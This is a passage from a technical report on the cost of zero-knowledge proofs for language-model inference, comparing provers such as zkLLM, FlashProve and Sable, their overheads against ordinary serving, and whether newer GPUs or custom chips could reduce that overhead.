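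Committing takes a lot of computation because the prover must process every number. Hash-based systems encode the data with redundancy and then hash it, while elliptic-curve systems combine the numbers with points on a curve. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based system that took 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to 2<sup>28</sup> numbers, about 270 million, and prove the commitment. Sable commits to over 400 times as many numbers for a 4,096-token request, though it uses a GPU and a smaller field.

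The provider can commit to the weights once and reuse that commitment for every request. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) explains that the provider usually has to compute new openings of the commitment for each request, because the points at which it must open the commitment depend on earlier messages in the proof.

Sable's 600 billion committed numbers for the longest text, about 19 for every weight in the model, are also too many to fit in the memory of the GPU or its host machine. Solberg's prover therefore works through the model one layer at a time, in two passes, and recomputes much of the witness instead of storing it. This makes the proof possible on one GPU but adds work.

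For the 4,096-token request, this extra work makes proving take about 50 times as long as running the model. The model does roughly 130 trillion multiplications with its weights, and the prover commits to 117 billion numbers, or one for about every 1,100 multiplications. Proving takes 92.5 seconds, or about 0.8 nanoseconds per committed number, including its lookups and its share of everything else. In that time, the same GPU does about 55,000 multiplications when it runs the model, which is about 50 times the 1,100 behind each committed number. To reduce the overhead, a prover has to commit to fewer numbers or spend less time on each.

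### Where six provers spend their time

Xia and colleagues ran six provers with public code on several workloads and sorted the running time into eight categories: witness generation, sumcheck, lookup, commitment, opening, hashing and encoding, data movement, and everything else. Of the six, zkLLM proves single passes of language models, and DeepProve, which Lim and Yong build on, can also prove whole replies. VeriLoRA proves steps of fine-tuning in which a developer adjusts a small set of added weights. Expander and ZKTorch each proved one part of a model, and VeriDP proved training steps for very small networks.

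| Prover | What it proved | Main shares of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | Opening 36%, witness generation about 32% |
| zkLLM | The same layer, 2,048 tokens | Witness generation 44%, opening 26% |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, 64 tokens | Opening 47%, witness generation 4% |
| VeriLoRA | The same step, 2,048 tokens | Opening 26%, witness generation 16%, with lookups between 27% and 39% |
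| DeepProve | A 270-million-parameter model on a GPU | Sumchecks and lookups that its timers can't separate 45–63%, commitment 18–25%, opening 5–9% |
| Expander | One transformer block | Sumcheck 80–85%, commitment and opening together 2–6% |
| ZKTorch | Part of a block, on a CPU | Commitment 56%, witness generation 14% |

No category dominates in all six systems. Opening takes almost half of VeriLoRA's time on short inputs but hardly any of Expander's. In zkLLM, doubling the input length is enough to make witness generation take longer than opening.

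The effect of input length matches the theory well. VeriLoRA took about 11.5 seconds to open the fixed weights of the 7-billion-parameter model, and this time varied by less than 1% between 64 and 2,048 tokens because, like the d<sup>2</sup> term, it depends on the weights and not on the text. The time to open the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds over the same range. In zkLLM, doubling the input from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens made the proof take only 1.42 times as long, and the ratio of proving time to running time fell from 341 to 249.

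Less proving time per token doesn't always mean a lower overhead, though. VeriLoRA's proof took 6.7 times as long for 32 times as many tokens, but its overhead rose from about 5,000 times to about 11,000 times. The plain fine-tuning step took only about three times as long, probably because a GPU that handles just 64 tokens spends much of its time loading weights and leaves its arithmetic units idle. Longer inputs reduce the overhead only if they make proving more efficient by a larger factor than they do the plain computation.

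In the one direct comparison, the choice of commitment affected proving time less than one might expect. Expander proved the same transformer block in about 14 seconds with either of two elliptic-curve commitments and in 9.3 seconds with a hash-based one. The hash-based proof was about seven times as large but took 60% less time to check. The hash-based version also used a smaller field, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the commitment.

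Data movement took at most 8% of proving time in the cases Xia and colleagues could measure. Running out of memory was a more serious problem. DeepProve used 60 GB of system memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024 tokens, on a model whose weights would fit in about 0.5 GB. One VeriLoRA run ran out of memory on a 40 GB GPU but finished on an 80 GB one.

Because proving time is spread this way, speeding up one part helps only so much. If zkLLM's witness generation at 2,048 tokens took no time, the prover would be about 1.8 times as fast. Eliminating the opening time at 1,024 tokens would make it about 1.6 times as fast. Xia and colleagues also tried four changes to zkLLM's software. Keeping the prover loaded between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and no longer writing intermediate data to disk saved 1.3. A method meant to be faster for the elliptic-curve sums added 1.3 seconds, and a new way to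 generate the witness added 2.2, although it had saved 4.8 on another server. The total went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They don't treat this result as a limit on what better software could do, and four changes to one program would be weak evidence for one.

The full-scale results also leave out hash-based provers, because Xia and colleagues found no public one that could run a large language model from end to end. All of those results come from designs that use 256-bit fields and elliptic curves. Sable and FlashProve use hashing and much smaller fields, and their proving time may divide quite differently. The zkLLM code in the software experiment also fails to tie the weights to the proved claim, so a proof still passes after someone alters the weights. Fixing this might make openings take longer than the table shows.

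### The cost of running the model

Someone has to run the model no matter how little computation the proof takes. The prover needs the correct intermediate values before it can fold them or commit to them, and for an ordinary model nobody knows how to get them with less work. A proved reply therefore takes at least as much computation as an unproved one.

The effect on the overhead depends on when the provider makes the proof. If the provider keeps the intermediate values while serving the reply, it runs the model only once. Because the overhead counts only the added work, it could in principle fall far below 1. If the provider keeps only the text and proves the reply later, it has to run the model again. The second run often takes less computing time than the first, because the model can process the known text in one pass. For Solberg's exchange, with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token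 reply, that pass would take about 2.1 seconds. The overhead of a later proof therefore can't fall below about 0.1 compared with serving the request alone, or about 0.9 compared with serving it in a batch.

This minimum applies to the function that the weights define, regardless of the model's advertised size. A prover may use any method to find the right answer. Xia and colleagues note that a provider can choose weights that make a nominally large model equivalent to a much smaller one. The provider could then run the small model, and proofs for the large one would still pass.

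A server can already avoid any work beyond running the model if the client does some of the work. *Maverick* describes a scheme in which the client evaluates part of the model itself and checks the server's matrix products as they arrive.

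## How far has the cost of proving a language model's output fallen?

In 2024, the fastest prover for large language models took 0.39 seconds per token on one GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters. By November 2026, three newer provers took between 0.009 and 0.024 seconds per token for models that use 16 to 32 billion parameters on each token. Adjusted for model size, proving time fell by a factor of roughly 40 to 70 in about two and a half years. Faster GPUs account for part of this drop, nearly all of which appeared in results from the last four months.

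### The first provers for language models

The earliest systems were compilers that translated a model into a circuit for a general-purpose SNARK. Solberg gives ZKML and ezkl as examples. Such a circuit breaks a matrix product into individual multiplications and additions, and the prover has to account for each one instead of proving the whole product with one sumcheck. A proof took about an hour for a GPT-2 model with 81 million parameters, and about 90 hours per word for a model with 1.5 billion.

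In 2024, zkLLM ran on a GPU and combined sumchecks for the matrix products with lookups for the other steps. Its largest published result is a proof for LLaMA-2-13B on a text of 2,048 tokens. The proof took 803 seconds on one A100, after a one-off 986 seconds to commit to the weights. It was smaller than 200 kB and hid the weights. The proving time was less than a quarter of that for the small GPT-2, although the model was about 160 times as large.

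Some later accounts make zkLLM look much slower than it was. *TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a statistical check that needs less computation, estimates that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 to validate. These figures are very close to 2,000 times zkLLM's one-off commitment time (986 seconds) and 2,000 times its proving time (803 seconds). *TopLoc* therefore seems to treat the commitment as the proof and the proof as the check, and to repeat both for every token. zkLLM takes about 13 minutes to prove a finished text of that length in a single pass.

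### Conflicting times for a 7-billion-parameter model

Published times for zkLLM on LLaMA-2-7B differ about tenfold, mainly because they cover different amounts of the model. Xia and colleagues measured 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens and 47.8 seconds for 2,048, but for only one of the model's 32 layers. Another published time, 388 seconds, is consistent with a proof of the whole model, since scaling the 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter model down to 7 billion parameters gives about 430.

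Multiplying the single-layer times by 32 gives 1,075 and 1,530 seconds, still about three to four times too long. The software changes that Xia and colleagues tried saved only a few seconds, so most of the gap has no clear explanation. The 13-billion-parameter result is a safer starting point for measuring progress because its text length and GPU are known.

The same difference in scope probably distorts zkLLM's overhead. Xia and colleagues' ratios of 341 and 249 imply that the plain computation took 0.10 and 0.19 seconds. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it needs at least 0.04 seconds to run the whole model over 1,024 tokens but could run one layer in under 2 milliseconds. The plain times therefore appear to cover all 32 layers, which would make the ratios far too low for a proof of the whole model.

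At the same speed, running the 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens would take about 0.36 seconds, so generating zkLLM's proof takes roughly 2,200 times as long as running the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described proofs as thousands of times slower than plain inference, citing zkLLM.

### Small models and whole replies

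Most provers published between zkLLM and the summer of 2026 handled much smaller models, and several ran on ordinary processors. zkGPT (2025) proves the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core server. Its developers timed zkLLM, which needs a GPU, at 15.8 seconds on the same model. They did not state the length of the text, but Xia and colleagues inferred 32 tokens from the matrix sizes, which would put zkGPT at 0.68 seconds per token.

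DeepProve (2026) added proofs of whole replies, so the prover no longer covers the earlier text again for each new token. For a 100-token reply to a 100-token prompt, 100 separate proofs would cover about 15,000 token positions, while one proof of the finished text covers 200. DeepProve's best reported rates on CPU servers are 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. zkAgent, which also proves whole sequences, takes about 0.30 seconds per generated token for a 512-token GPT-2 text, down from 0.40 in an earlier version.

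These systems were slower than zkLLM relative to model size. DeepProve takes about 2.6 to 2.8 seconds per token for each billion parameters, compared with 0.03 for zkLLM. Much of that difference must come from using CPUs. Attempts at larger models without a GPU were even slower. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, noze's review of published numbers, cites a 2025 preprint by Xie, Lu and colleagues in which proving Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters takes 150 seconds per token on a single core.

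One system, VerInf, did reach the scale of the largest open models. It took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, or about 51 seconds per token, according to Anthropic figures reported by Infobae. FlashProve proves the same model more than 5,000 times as fast. That comparison exaggerates the field's progress because VerInf was about 100 times slower, per billion parameters used for each token, than zkLLM had been in 2024.

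### Attestable

On 11 August 2026, the startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding and said it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs. Its blog reports speeds for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 of 53 tokens per second for a single 16,000-token text and 77 per second for four 4,000-token texts together. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and a CPU checks one in less than two thirds of a second. The prover accepts at most 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model can handle.

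Attestable labelled these numbers "alpha results" and published little that would let others assess them. noze found no name for the proof system, no field size and no soundness analysis, so outsiders can't check Attestable's claim of 100-bit security. Attestable also left out the total proving time and the prover's memory use. It writes in one place that it converts all matrix multiplications to integers and in another that it uses floating point for almost all operations, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. In November, Infobae reported that the company had still not released its code.

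The speed is plausible because Solberg reached a similar speed with public code. Attestable's rates work out to 0.61 milliseconds per token per billion parameters for the long text and 0.42 for the four shorter ones. Sable takes 0.75 and 0.48 milliseconds for texts of the same lengths on a different GPU, an RTX PRO 6000. In Solberg's cost model, that GPU is about equal to an H100 for this work.

Attestable's proof sizes and checking times have no such support. Sable's proofs for these texts are at least 30 times as large and take at least 40 times as long to check. Solberg plans to shrink them by recursion, which means proving that the verifier accepted the first proof and sending only the second, smaller proof. He estimates that proving the verifier's hashing would add about 6% to the proving time for a 4,096-token text, so shrinking the proofs need not slow proving much. But he hasn't finished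 the recursion, and Attestable hasn't said how it makes its proofs small.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and with some help from Anthropic's model Claude. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. Unlike Attestable's prover, FlashProve comes with its code and a specification, so others can inspect it and repeat the measurements.

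FlashProve's integer version of the model starts from a third party's 4-bit copy of the weights. Like Sable, FlashProve uses lookup tables for the non-linear steps and a hash-based commitment, but its field has about 2<sup>64</sup> elements, compared with Sable's 2<sup>31</sup>.

#### The weight commitment

A customer downloads 6.5 MB of commitment data once and then a proof for each request. Solberg gives the limit for each commitment as 688,127 batches, which is about 16.5 million requests if the provider fills every batch with 24. If the provider proved each request separately, the commitment would last for only 688,127 requests.

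Renewing the commitment adds little time per request. At 223 seconds per batch, one GPU running continuously would take almost five years to use up a commitment. Preparing one takes 39 minutes, which adds about a seventh of a millisecond per request when spread over 16.5 million requests. A provider that makes few proofs spends more time on each, since it still has to commit to the whole model. If customers only ever ask for a hundred proofs, the commitment adds 23 seconds per request, more than twice the proving time of a batched request.

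#### Streaming and experts

Llama 4 Maverick's 400.7 billion parameters take up about 200 GB at 4 bits each, but the GPU has only 80 GB of memory. FlashProve keeps the weights in the host machine's memory and streams them through the GPU in layer-sized segments. This lets one GPU prove the output of a model that takes several GPUs to serve.

The model's design also reduces the prover's work. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large set of alternative weight blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Each token uses 16.15 billion parameters, about 4% of the total. The prover has to account for the choice of experts and the multiplications that use those parameters, but not for multiplications the model skipped.

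The 4% figure overstates the saving for a short text. The model sends different tokens to different experts, so a text of 1,024 tokens can use a large part of the weights while giving each expert only a few tokens. In the formula 1/d + 1/T from the previous section, T is then the number of tokens a particular expert receives, which can be far smaller than the number in the text.

This probably explains why FlashProve depends so much on batching. It takes 58.8 seconds to prove one request and 223 seconds to prove 24. If each batch takes a fixed amount of time plus the same extra time for every request, the fixed part is about 52 seconds and each request adds about 7. Fixed work therefore takes up almost nine tenths of the time when a request is proved alone. Batches larger than 24 would help only modestly, because the time per request is already down to 9.3 seconds and couldn't fall below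 about 7.

Sable shows the same pattern. By the same calculation, fixed work takes about 42% of the time for a single 4,096-token text with Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model that uses all its weights for every token. It takes about 62% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of the 128 experts in each layer for each token.

#### The measured overhead

The overhead of 72 to 94 times that Help Net Security reports is measured against vLLM, a widely used serving engine, running the same model in 8-bit floating point on eight H100s. The prover handles 110 tokens per second, so these ratios imply that each serving GPU processed about 7,900 tokens per second on average and 10,300 at the heaviest load.

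### Compared with generating text

Ticong notes that these ratios apply to prefill, in which the model processes a known text in one pass. During prefill, a GPU loads each block of weights once and applies it to thousands of tokens. During generation, it loads the weights again for every new token of the reply. A generated token therefore takes much more GPU time than a prompt token, but the prover handles both in the same pass, so the ratios would be different for the replies a customer receives.

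In Solberg's measurements of Qwen2.5-32B in 8-bit floating point, the GPU processes about 9,000 prompt tokens per second with 32 requests at once but generates only 542, so generating a token takes about 17 times as much GPU time as processing a prompt token. With a single request, it generates 25 tokens per second, and the ratio is about 350.

Sable proves about 44 tokens per second for a 4,096-token text. Proving a token therefore takes about 200 times as much GPU time as prefill, 12 times as much as generation in a batch of 32, and 0.6 times as much as generation for a single user. At low load, FlashProve takes only slightly more GPU time than generation. It proves 110 tokens per second on an H100, while NVIDIA reports that eight of its newer B200 GPUs can generate over 1,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 4 Maverick, or about 125 per GPU. However, NVIDIA was trying to make one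 reply as fast as possible, which uses the GPUs inefficiently.

A realistic request contains both a prompt and a reply. If the overhead against prefill is h, a generated token takes k times as much GPU time to serve as a prompt token, and the request has P prompt tokens and G reply tokens, the overhead for the whole request is

h × (P + G) / (P + kG).

With h = 80 and k = 17, the overhead is about 9 for a 1,024-token request split evenly between prompt and reply. It rises to about 27 if the prompt has 900 tokens and the reply has 124.

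On these assumptions, FlashProve's overhead would already be below the threshold of 10 when the reply is at least as long as the prompt. But k = 17 comes from a dense model and a batch of 32. A busy provider may generate text for hundreds of users at once, which makes generation more efficient and so reduces k. At k = 10, the evenly divided request has an overhead of about 15. Many commercial requests also contain a long document or history and ask for a short answer, which brings the overhead closer to the prefill figure. For a 4,096-token prompt with a 512-token reply, the 8-bit server in Solberg's test uses about 1.4 seconds of GPU time per request in a batch of 32, and a Sable proof would take about 74 times as long.

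### The provers side by side

The table lists each prover's time per token, in total and per billion parameters used for that token. Attestable's proving times are calculated from its published rates.

| Prover | Model and active parameters | Tokens proved together | Hardware | Proving time | Seconds per token | Milliseconds per token per billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 0.39 | 30 |
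| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, 0.124 billion | 32 (inferred) | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | 0.68 | 5,500 |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | Whole reply | CPU server | 86 tokens per minute | 0.70 | 2,600 |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 16,384 | H100 | About 310 s | 0.019 | 0.61 |
| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 4 × 4,096 | H100 | About 213 s | 0.013 | 0.42 |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 16.15 billion | 1,024 | H100 | 58.8 s | 0.057 | 3.6 |
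| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 16.15 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.009 | 0.56 |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.023 | 0.69 |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3.3 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 0.021 | 6.3 |

This comparison omits the early compilers because their published proving times don't come with a comparable text length. A 90-hour proof for one output token may also cover the processing of a long prompt, so dividing by one token would overstate the time per token.

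Even the last column gives only a rough ranking of the provers. The two Sable rows come from the same prover on the same GPU, but the result for the mixture of experts is nine times worse because attention and the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights take about as much work as they would if every token used every expert. Dividing by total parameters instead would make the two Sable results nearly equal, but would also make FlashProve look about 30 times faster than Sable on the dense model, which is just as misleading.

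Proving time can also differ between models with equal parameter counts. Qwen3-32B has the same number of layers and the same width as Qwen2.5-32B, but 64 attention heads instead of 40. Sable takes 121.8 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen3-32B, a third longer than for Qwen2.5-32B. At 16,384 tokens the difference grows to 68%, partly because attention takes a larger share of the work and partly because the prover runs short of GPU memory and has to turn off an optimisation.

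The provers also prove different things. FlashProve hides the weights and Sable doesn't, which favours Sable on speed. But Sable checks the whole reply, while FlashProve checks one word by default, doesn't check sampling and would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. FlashProve's texts are also short enough that attention is a small part of the work, unlike Sable's longest ones.

A prover can also be faster because the model it proves is less precise. Sable's integer model scores 1.4 percentage points below the 16-bit original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Solberg estimates that storing two of the inputs to attention with 12 bits instead of 8 would recover about a third of the lost accuracy in predicting text. It would also add an estimated 30% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384. Song's spot-checking prover, which avoids the conversion to integers,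 takes 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

Developers also leave different setup steps out of their timings. Sable's 92.5 seconds exclude the roughly 24 minutes needed to compile its GPU programs the first time a machine uses them. For DeepProve, Xia and colleagues measured a setup time of 295 to 460 seconds, longer than the 270 seconds it then took to prove 64 tokens on a GPU. Even without setup, that is more than four seconds per token, about six times as long as DeepProve's developers reported for the same model on a CPU. Fixed work adds more time per token when the text is short, so a developer's best rate is a poor guide to the proving time for a typical request.

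Published ratios need to be read as carefully as published times. *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, puts the overhead for a small network at a factor of around 1,000, but when noze checked this against the paper's two times, 0.6 and 0.008 seconds, the ratio was 75.

### The rate of decline

Proving time per token and per billion active parameters fell from 30 milliseconds with zkLLM in April 2024 to between 0.42 and 0.75 milliseconds with the provers of late 2026, for dense models or large batches. That is a 40- to 72-fold drop in a little over two and a half years, or a factor of about 4 to 5 per year.

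Part of Sable's 40- to 64-fold improvement over zkLLM came from better GPUs. Solberg notes that the RTX PRO 6000 has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100 and runs at a higher clock speed. Dividing the improvement by 3.5 leaves 11- to 18-fold, or about 2.5- to 3-fold per year. This still somewhat overstates the new software's contribution because it ignores the difference in clock speed.

The overhead is a better measure, because a faster GPU also speeds up the plain computation. Relative to prefill, it fell from roughly 2,200 for zkLLM to between 72 and 94 for FlashProve and about 200 for Sable. These figures imply that the overhead fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3.8 per year. They understate the progress a little, because the estimate for zkLLM assumes plain 16-bit serving and the later figures use faster 8-bit serving. On Solberg's GPU, a 4,096-token prompt takes 1.6 times as long in 16-bit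 as in 8-bit floating point. Correcting for that raises the yearly factor to between 3 and 4.5, so a fair overall range is 2.5 to 4.5.

For a single short request, proving time has fallen more slowly. FlashProve takes 3.6 milliseconds per token per billion active parameters to prove one request alone, only about 8 times faster than zkLLM. That is a factor of 2.3 per year, without adjusting for the newer GPU. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to prove efficiently one request at a time, but many of the largest models now use that design.

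The decline would look far steeper if measured from the first provers. Proving time fell from 90 hours per word to 0.009 seconds per token, a 36-million-fold improvement, even though the newer model uses about ten times as many parameters per token. Most of that improvement comes from proving thousands of tokens together instead of one word at a time, a change that a prover can make only once. FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single next word after a 1,024-token text, about a 5,500-fold improvement over 90 hours.

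The yearly factors also suggest a smoother decline than the published results show. No public system clearly improved on zkLLM for large models until August 2026. Then three teams reached about the same speed within four months. FlashProve and Sable, the two whose methods are public, both replaced zkLLM's 256-bit field and elliptic curves with much smaller fields and hashing. Two and a half years of results with only one large improvement are a weak basis for a trend, and the large-model results from mid-2024 to mid-2026 alone would have shown almost no decline in cost.

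## Can hardware close the remaining gap?

A faster chip lowers the price of a proof, but it lowers the overhead only if it speeds up the prover more than the model. Suppose a new GPU rents for the same hourly price as today's and runs both the prover and the model twice as fast. Sable's 4,096-token proof would then cost 3.2 cents instead of 6.4, and running the model would cost about 0.065 cents instead of 0.13. The proof would still cost about 50 times as much as the run.

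Someone who orders a single proof of a security analysis cares about the price, so any faster GPU helps. A provider that proves every reply, or one in every 1,000, needs some multiple of its serving capacity, and that multiple stays the same if the model and the prover speed up equally. General progress in chips is therefore a reason to expect lower prices. Anyone who also predicts lower overhead has to explain why provers would speed up more than models.

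### Which side newer GPUs favour

Most of a model's arithmetic runs on a GPU's tensor cores, which multiply blocks of low-precision numbers. Most provers instead rely almost entirely on the GPU's ordinary 32-bit cores. The table lists peak rates for four NVIDIA GPUs, oldest first, in trillions of operations per second. The rates exclude the doubling that NVIDIA advertises for matrices with many zeros, and the Rubin figures are preliminary.

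| GPU | 4-bit floating point | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integer | 32-bit floating point, ordinary cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | None | 2,000 | 2,000 | 68 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 75 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 13,500 | 4,500 | About 150 | 75 |
| Rubin | 35,000 | 17,500 | 250 | 130 |

Provers need 32-bit integer arithmetic, but the specifications don't list its speed, and the last column is only a rough guide to it. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell Ultra uses the same cores for integer and floating-point arithmetic.

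Rubin performs 8-bit floating-point arithmetic almost nine times as fast as the H100, but its ordinary cores are only 1.9 times as fast. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write its own memory, is about 6.5 times as high.

How much a prover gains from these changes depends on what limits its speed. On an A100, Xia and colleagues found that simple sumchecks ran about as fast as the GPU could issue integer instructions. Memory bandwidth limited the encoding of data before hashing, and lookups spent much of their time waiting for threads to synchronise. Faster memory would therefore speed up the encoding but do little for the sumchecks.

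Moving both the model and a prover with an overhead of 80 from H100s to Rubin would, at peak rates, raise the overhead to about 110 if memory bandwidth limits the prover, and about 360 if the ordinary cores do. Serving the model in 4-bit numbers could double both figures. Real servers gain less than the peak rates suggest, especially when generating text, because memory bandwidth then limits the model too. Even so, these specifications give no reason to expect the overhead to fall without changes to the prover.

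Chipmakers are also building more specialised hardware for running models. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a system that splits AI work between the Rubin GPU and a separate chip, Groq 3, with each handling the phases that suit it best. Such a chip can help a prover only if someone finds a way to run the prover on it.

### The loss of fast 8-bit integers

The sharpest change in the table is the drop in 8-bit integer speed. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026) puts the cut in Blackwell Ultra at about 30-fold and notes that NVIDIA slowed the format without removing it. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* that the chip trades 8-bit integer and 64-bit floating-point speed for up to 50% more 4-bit speed. Rubin recovers very little of the lost 8-bit integer speed.

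This matters for proofs because exact integer models such as Sable's use 8-bit integers. *EmuGEMM* (2026) explains that tensor cores multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32 bits with no rounding error, so every machine gets the same result.

The loss would slow proving only modestly. In Sable, running the model takes about 2% as long as proving it, so an eightfold slowdown in that step, matching the drop from the H100 to Rubin, would add about 14% to the proving time. Serving would slow far more, because a provider that wanted to serve exactly the integer model it proves would have one seventieth of Rubin's 8-bit floating-point speed.

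A method developed for scientific computing gets around this by splitting each number into pieces small enough for low-precision floating point to handle exactly. An 8-bit integer splits into two 4-bit pieces, and 8-bit floating point can represent every value of each piece. One integer multiplication then takes four small ones. If Rubin adds up the products without dropping any bits, it could multiply 8-bit integers at about 4,400 trillion operations per second, or 17 times its native rate. That is still a quarter of its floating-point speed, so exact arithmetic would take more chip time for every reply, whether or not anyone asked for a proof.

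NVIDIA already uses similar methods for 64-bit matrix products. It rates Rubin at 200 trillion operations per second with emulation on tensor cores, compared with 33 trillion without. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) projects a larger gain for Blackwell Ultra, from about 1.4 trillion operations per second to at most 135 trillion, but the projection comes from a performance model, not a working program. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the approach to 4-bit numbers.

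### Field arithmetic on tensor cores

Splitting numbers could also let the prover do its own arithmetic on tensor cores. For example, to multiply both 47 and 83 by 26 using decimal digits, the chip can multiply a small matrix made from the digits of 26 by a matrix made from the digits of 47 and 83. For 47, this gives 6 × 7 = 42 in the units place, 2 × 7 + 6 × 4 = 38 in the tens place and 2 × 4 = 8 in the hundreds place. Carrying then gives 47 × 26 = 42 + 380 + 800 = 1,222. The matrix made from 26 also works for 83 and any other number in the batch. The ordinary cores then only have to carry and take the remainder modulo the prime.

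In a 31-bit field, splitting each number into eight 4-bit pieces turns one field multiplication into 64 small ones. At its peak 8-bit floating-point rate, Rubin could do nearly 140 trillion field multiplications per second this way. Its ordinary cores could do roughly 12 trillion, assuming that each field multiplication takes five or six instructions and that integer instructions run as fast as floating-point ones. The possible gain is therefore around tenfold, before accounting for the time spent on carrying and taking remainders. A program can reduce that time by adding up many products before taking a remainder.

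Larger fields make the method less attractive. A 256-bit number has eight times as many pieces as a 32-bit one, so a direct multiplication takes 64 times as many small products.

Two recent systems show that the approach works. TensorZKP, which Xia and colleagues include in their review, rewrites sumchecks and encoding as matrix products for tensor cores and reports a 36.2-fold speed-up over a prover on ordinary GPU cores. MORPH does high-precision modular arithmetic on the matrix units of Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip. It reports up to 10 times the throughput of an earlier GPU system on the number-theoretic transform (NTT), which converts between representations of a polynomial. It reports only equal speed on elliptic-curve sums. Neither system was tested on a neural network, so a language-model prover may gain much less.

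Tensor cores are the most promising route to a lower overhead, because a prover that uses them speeds up along with the model as the hardware improves. Moving the prover's work onto them would also bring a one-time reduction in overhead. After that, the overhead would stay about level unless the prover itself became more efficient.

### When only one step gets faster

Hardware papers often report the speed-up of a single operation, which can be far larger than the speed-up of the whole proof. If a step takes a share s of the proving time and becomes k times as fast, the whole proof becomes 1/(1 − s + s/k) times as fast. Even if the step took no time, the whole proof would be only 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

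Openings take 46.7% of VeriLoRA's proving time at 64 tokens, so removing them would make proving at most 1.9 times as fast. At 2,048 tokens they take 26.1%, and the limit falls to 1.35 times.

Cutting an overhead from 80 to 10 requires an eightfold speed-up. To achieve that, the accelerated steps must take up at least 87.5% of the original proving time if the hardware does them instantly, or 92% if it does them 20 times as fast. A chip that accelerates a single operation can't achieve this when proving time is spread across several operations, as it is in most of the provers that Xia and colleagues measured.

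Published systems show the same effect. Chimera, a GPU system, made its sumcheck stage almost 8 times as fast, but the complete proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast, because the commitment became the bottleneck. *ZKProphet* (2025) found that once GPU developers had optimised elliptic-curve sums, the NTT took most of the time, and it attributed this to the GPU's 32-bit integer circuits. Xia and colleagues instead attribute it to the way the NTT reads memory, since in their tests the NTT used at most 17% of the available integer rate. If they are right, rearranging the data would help more than adding integer circuits.

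The four changes in their software experiment on zkLLM left the total time almost unchanged, which shows how hard even one step can be to speed up. For the elliptic-curve sums, they tried Pippenger's algorithm, which groups terms so that large sums need fewer additions. Their first version split the work badly and left much of the GPU idle. After tuning, the three large openings took about as long as before, and the three small ones took a third longer because the algorithm's fixed work took more time than the grouping saved. Another change failed its correctness check when they compiled it with a newer version of NVIDIA's tools. Keeping the prover loaded between stages helped most, cutting the total wait, including start-up, from 34.8 to 28.5 seconds.

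### FPGAs and chip designs

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It runs at a lower clock speed than a GPU, but data can stream through a circuit built for a single task, which suits hashing well. Hirner and colleagues, whose work Xia and colleagues also review, found that scattered memory accesses limited the encoding step of a hash-based commitment. They reorganised the code to avoid the scattered writes and fed the results directly into the hashing circuit. This made committing up to 264 times as fast as the CPU software, but made a complete proof using the commitment only 3.85 times as fast.

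Custom chips, or ASICs, have permanently fixed circuits and can be faster still. Their reported speed-ups depend heavily on the hardware they are compared with. PipeSC, a design for sumchecks, is up to 2,756 times as fast as a CPU library but about 5 times as fast as a GPU system. UniZK, a design for hash-based proofs, averages 97 times the speed of a CPU and 46 times that of a GPU. AI providers already generate proofs on GPUs, so only the GPU comparisons are much use for judging the remaining gap. If a chip sped up proofs for language models 46-fold, an 80-fold overhead would fall below 2-fold in chip time, though the overhead in money would depend on the chip's cost.

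No one has shown such a gain for a language model. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 accelerators, of which only three were tested on a machine-learning model or circuit. All three tests used convolutional networks, the older type common in image recognition. Nine accelerators mainly speed up elliptic-curve sums or the NTT, none is built around lookups, and only one speeds up witness generation. The largest generic tests had about a billion constraints, while Sable commits to over 100 times as many numbers for a 4,096-token request.

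### The companies building proving chips

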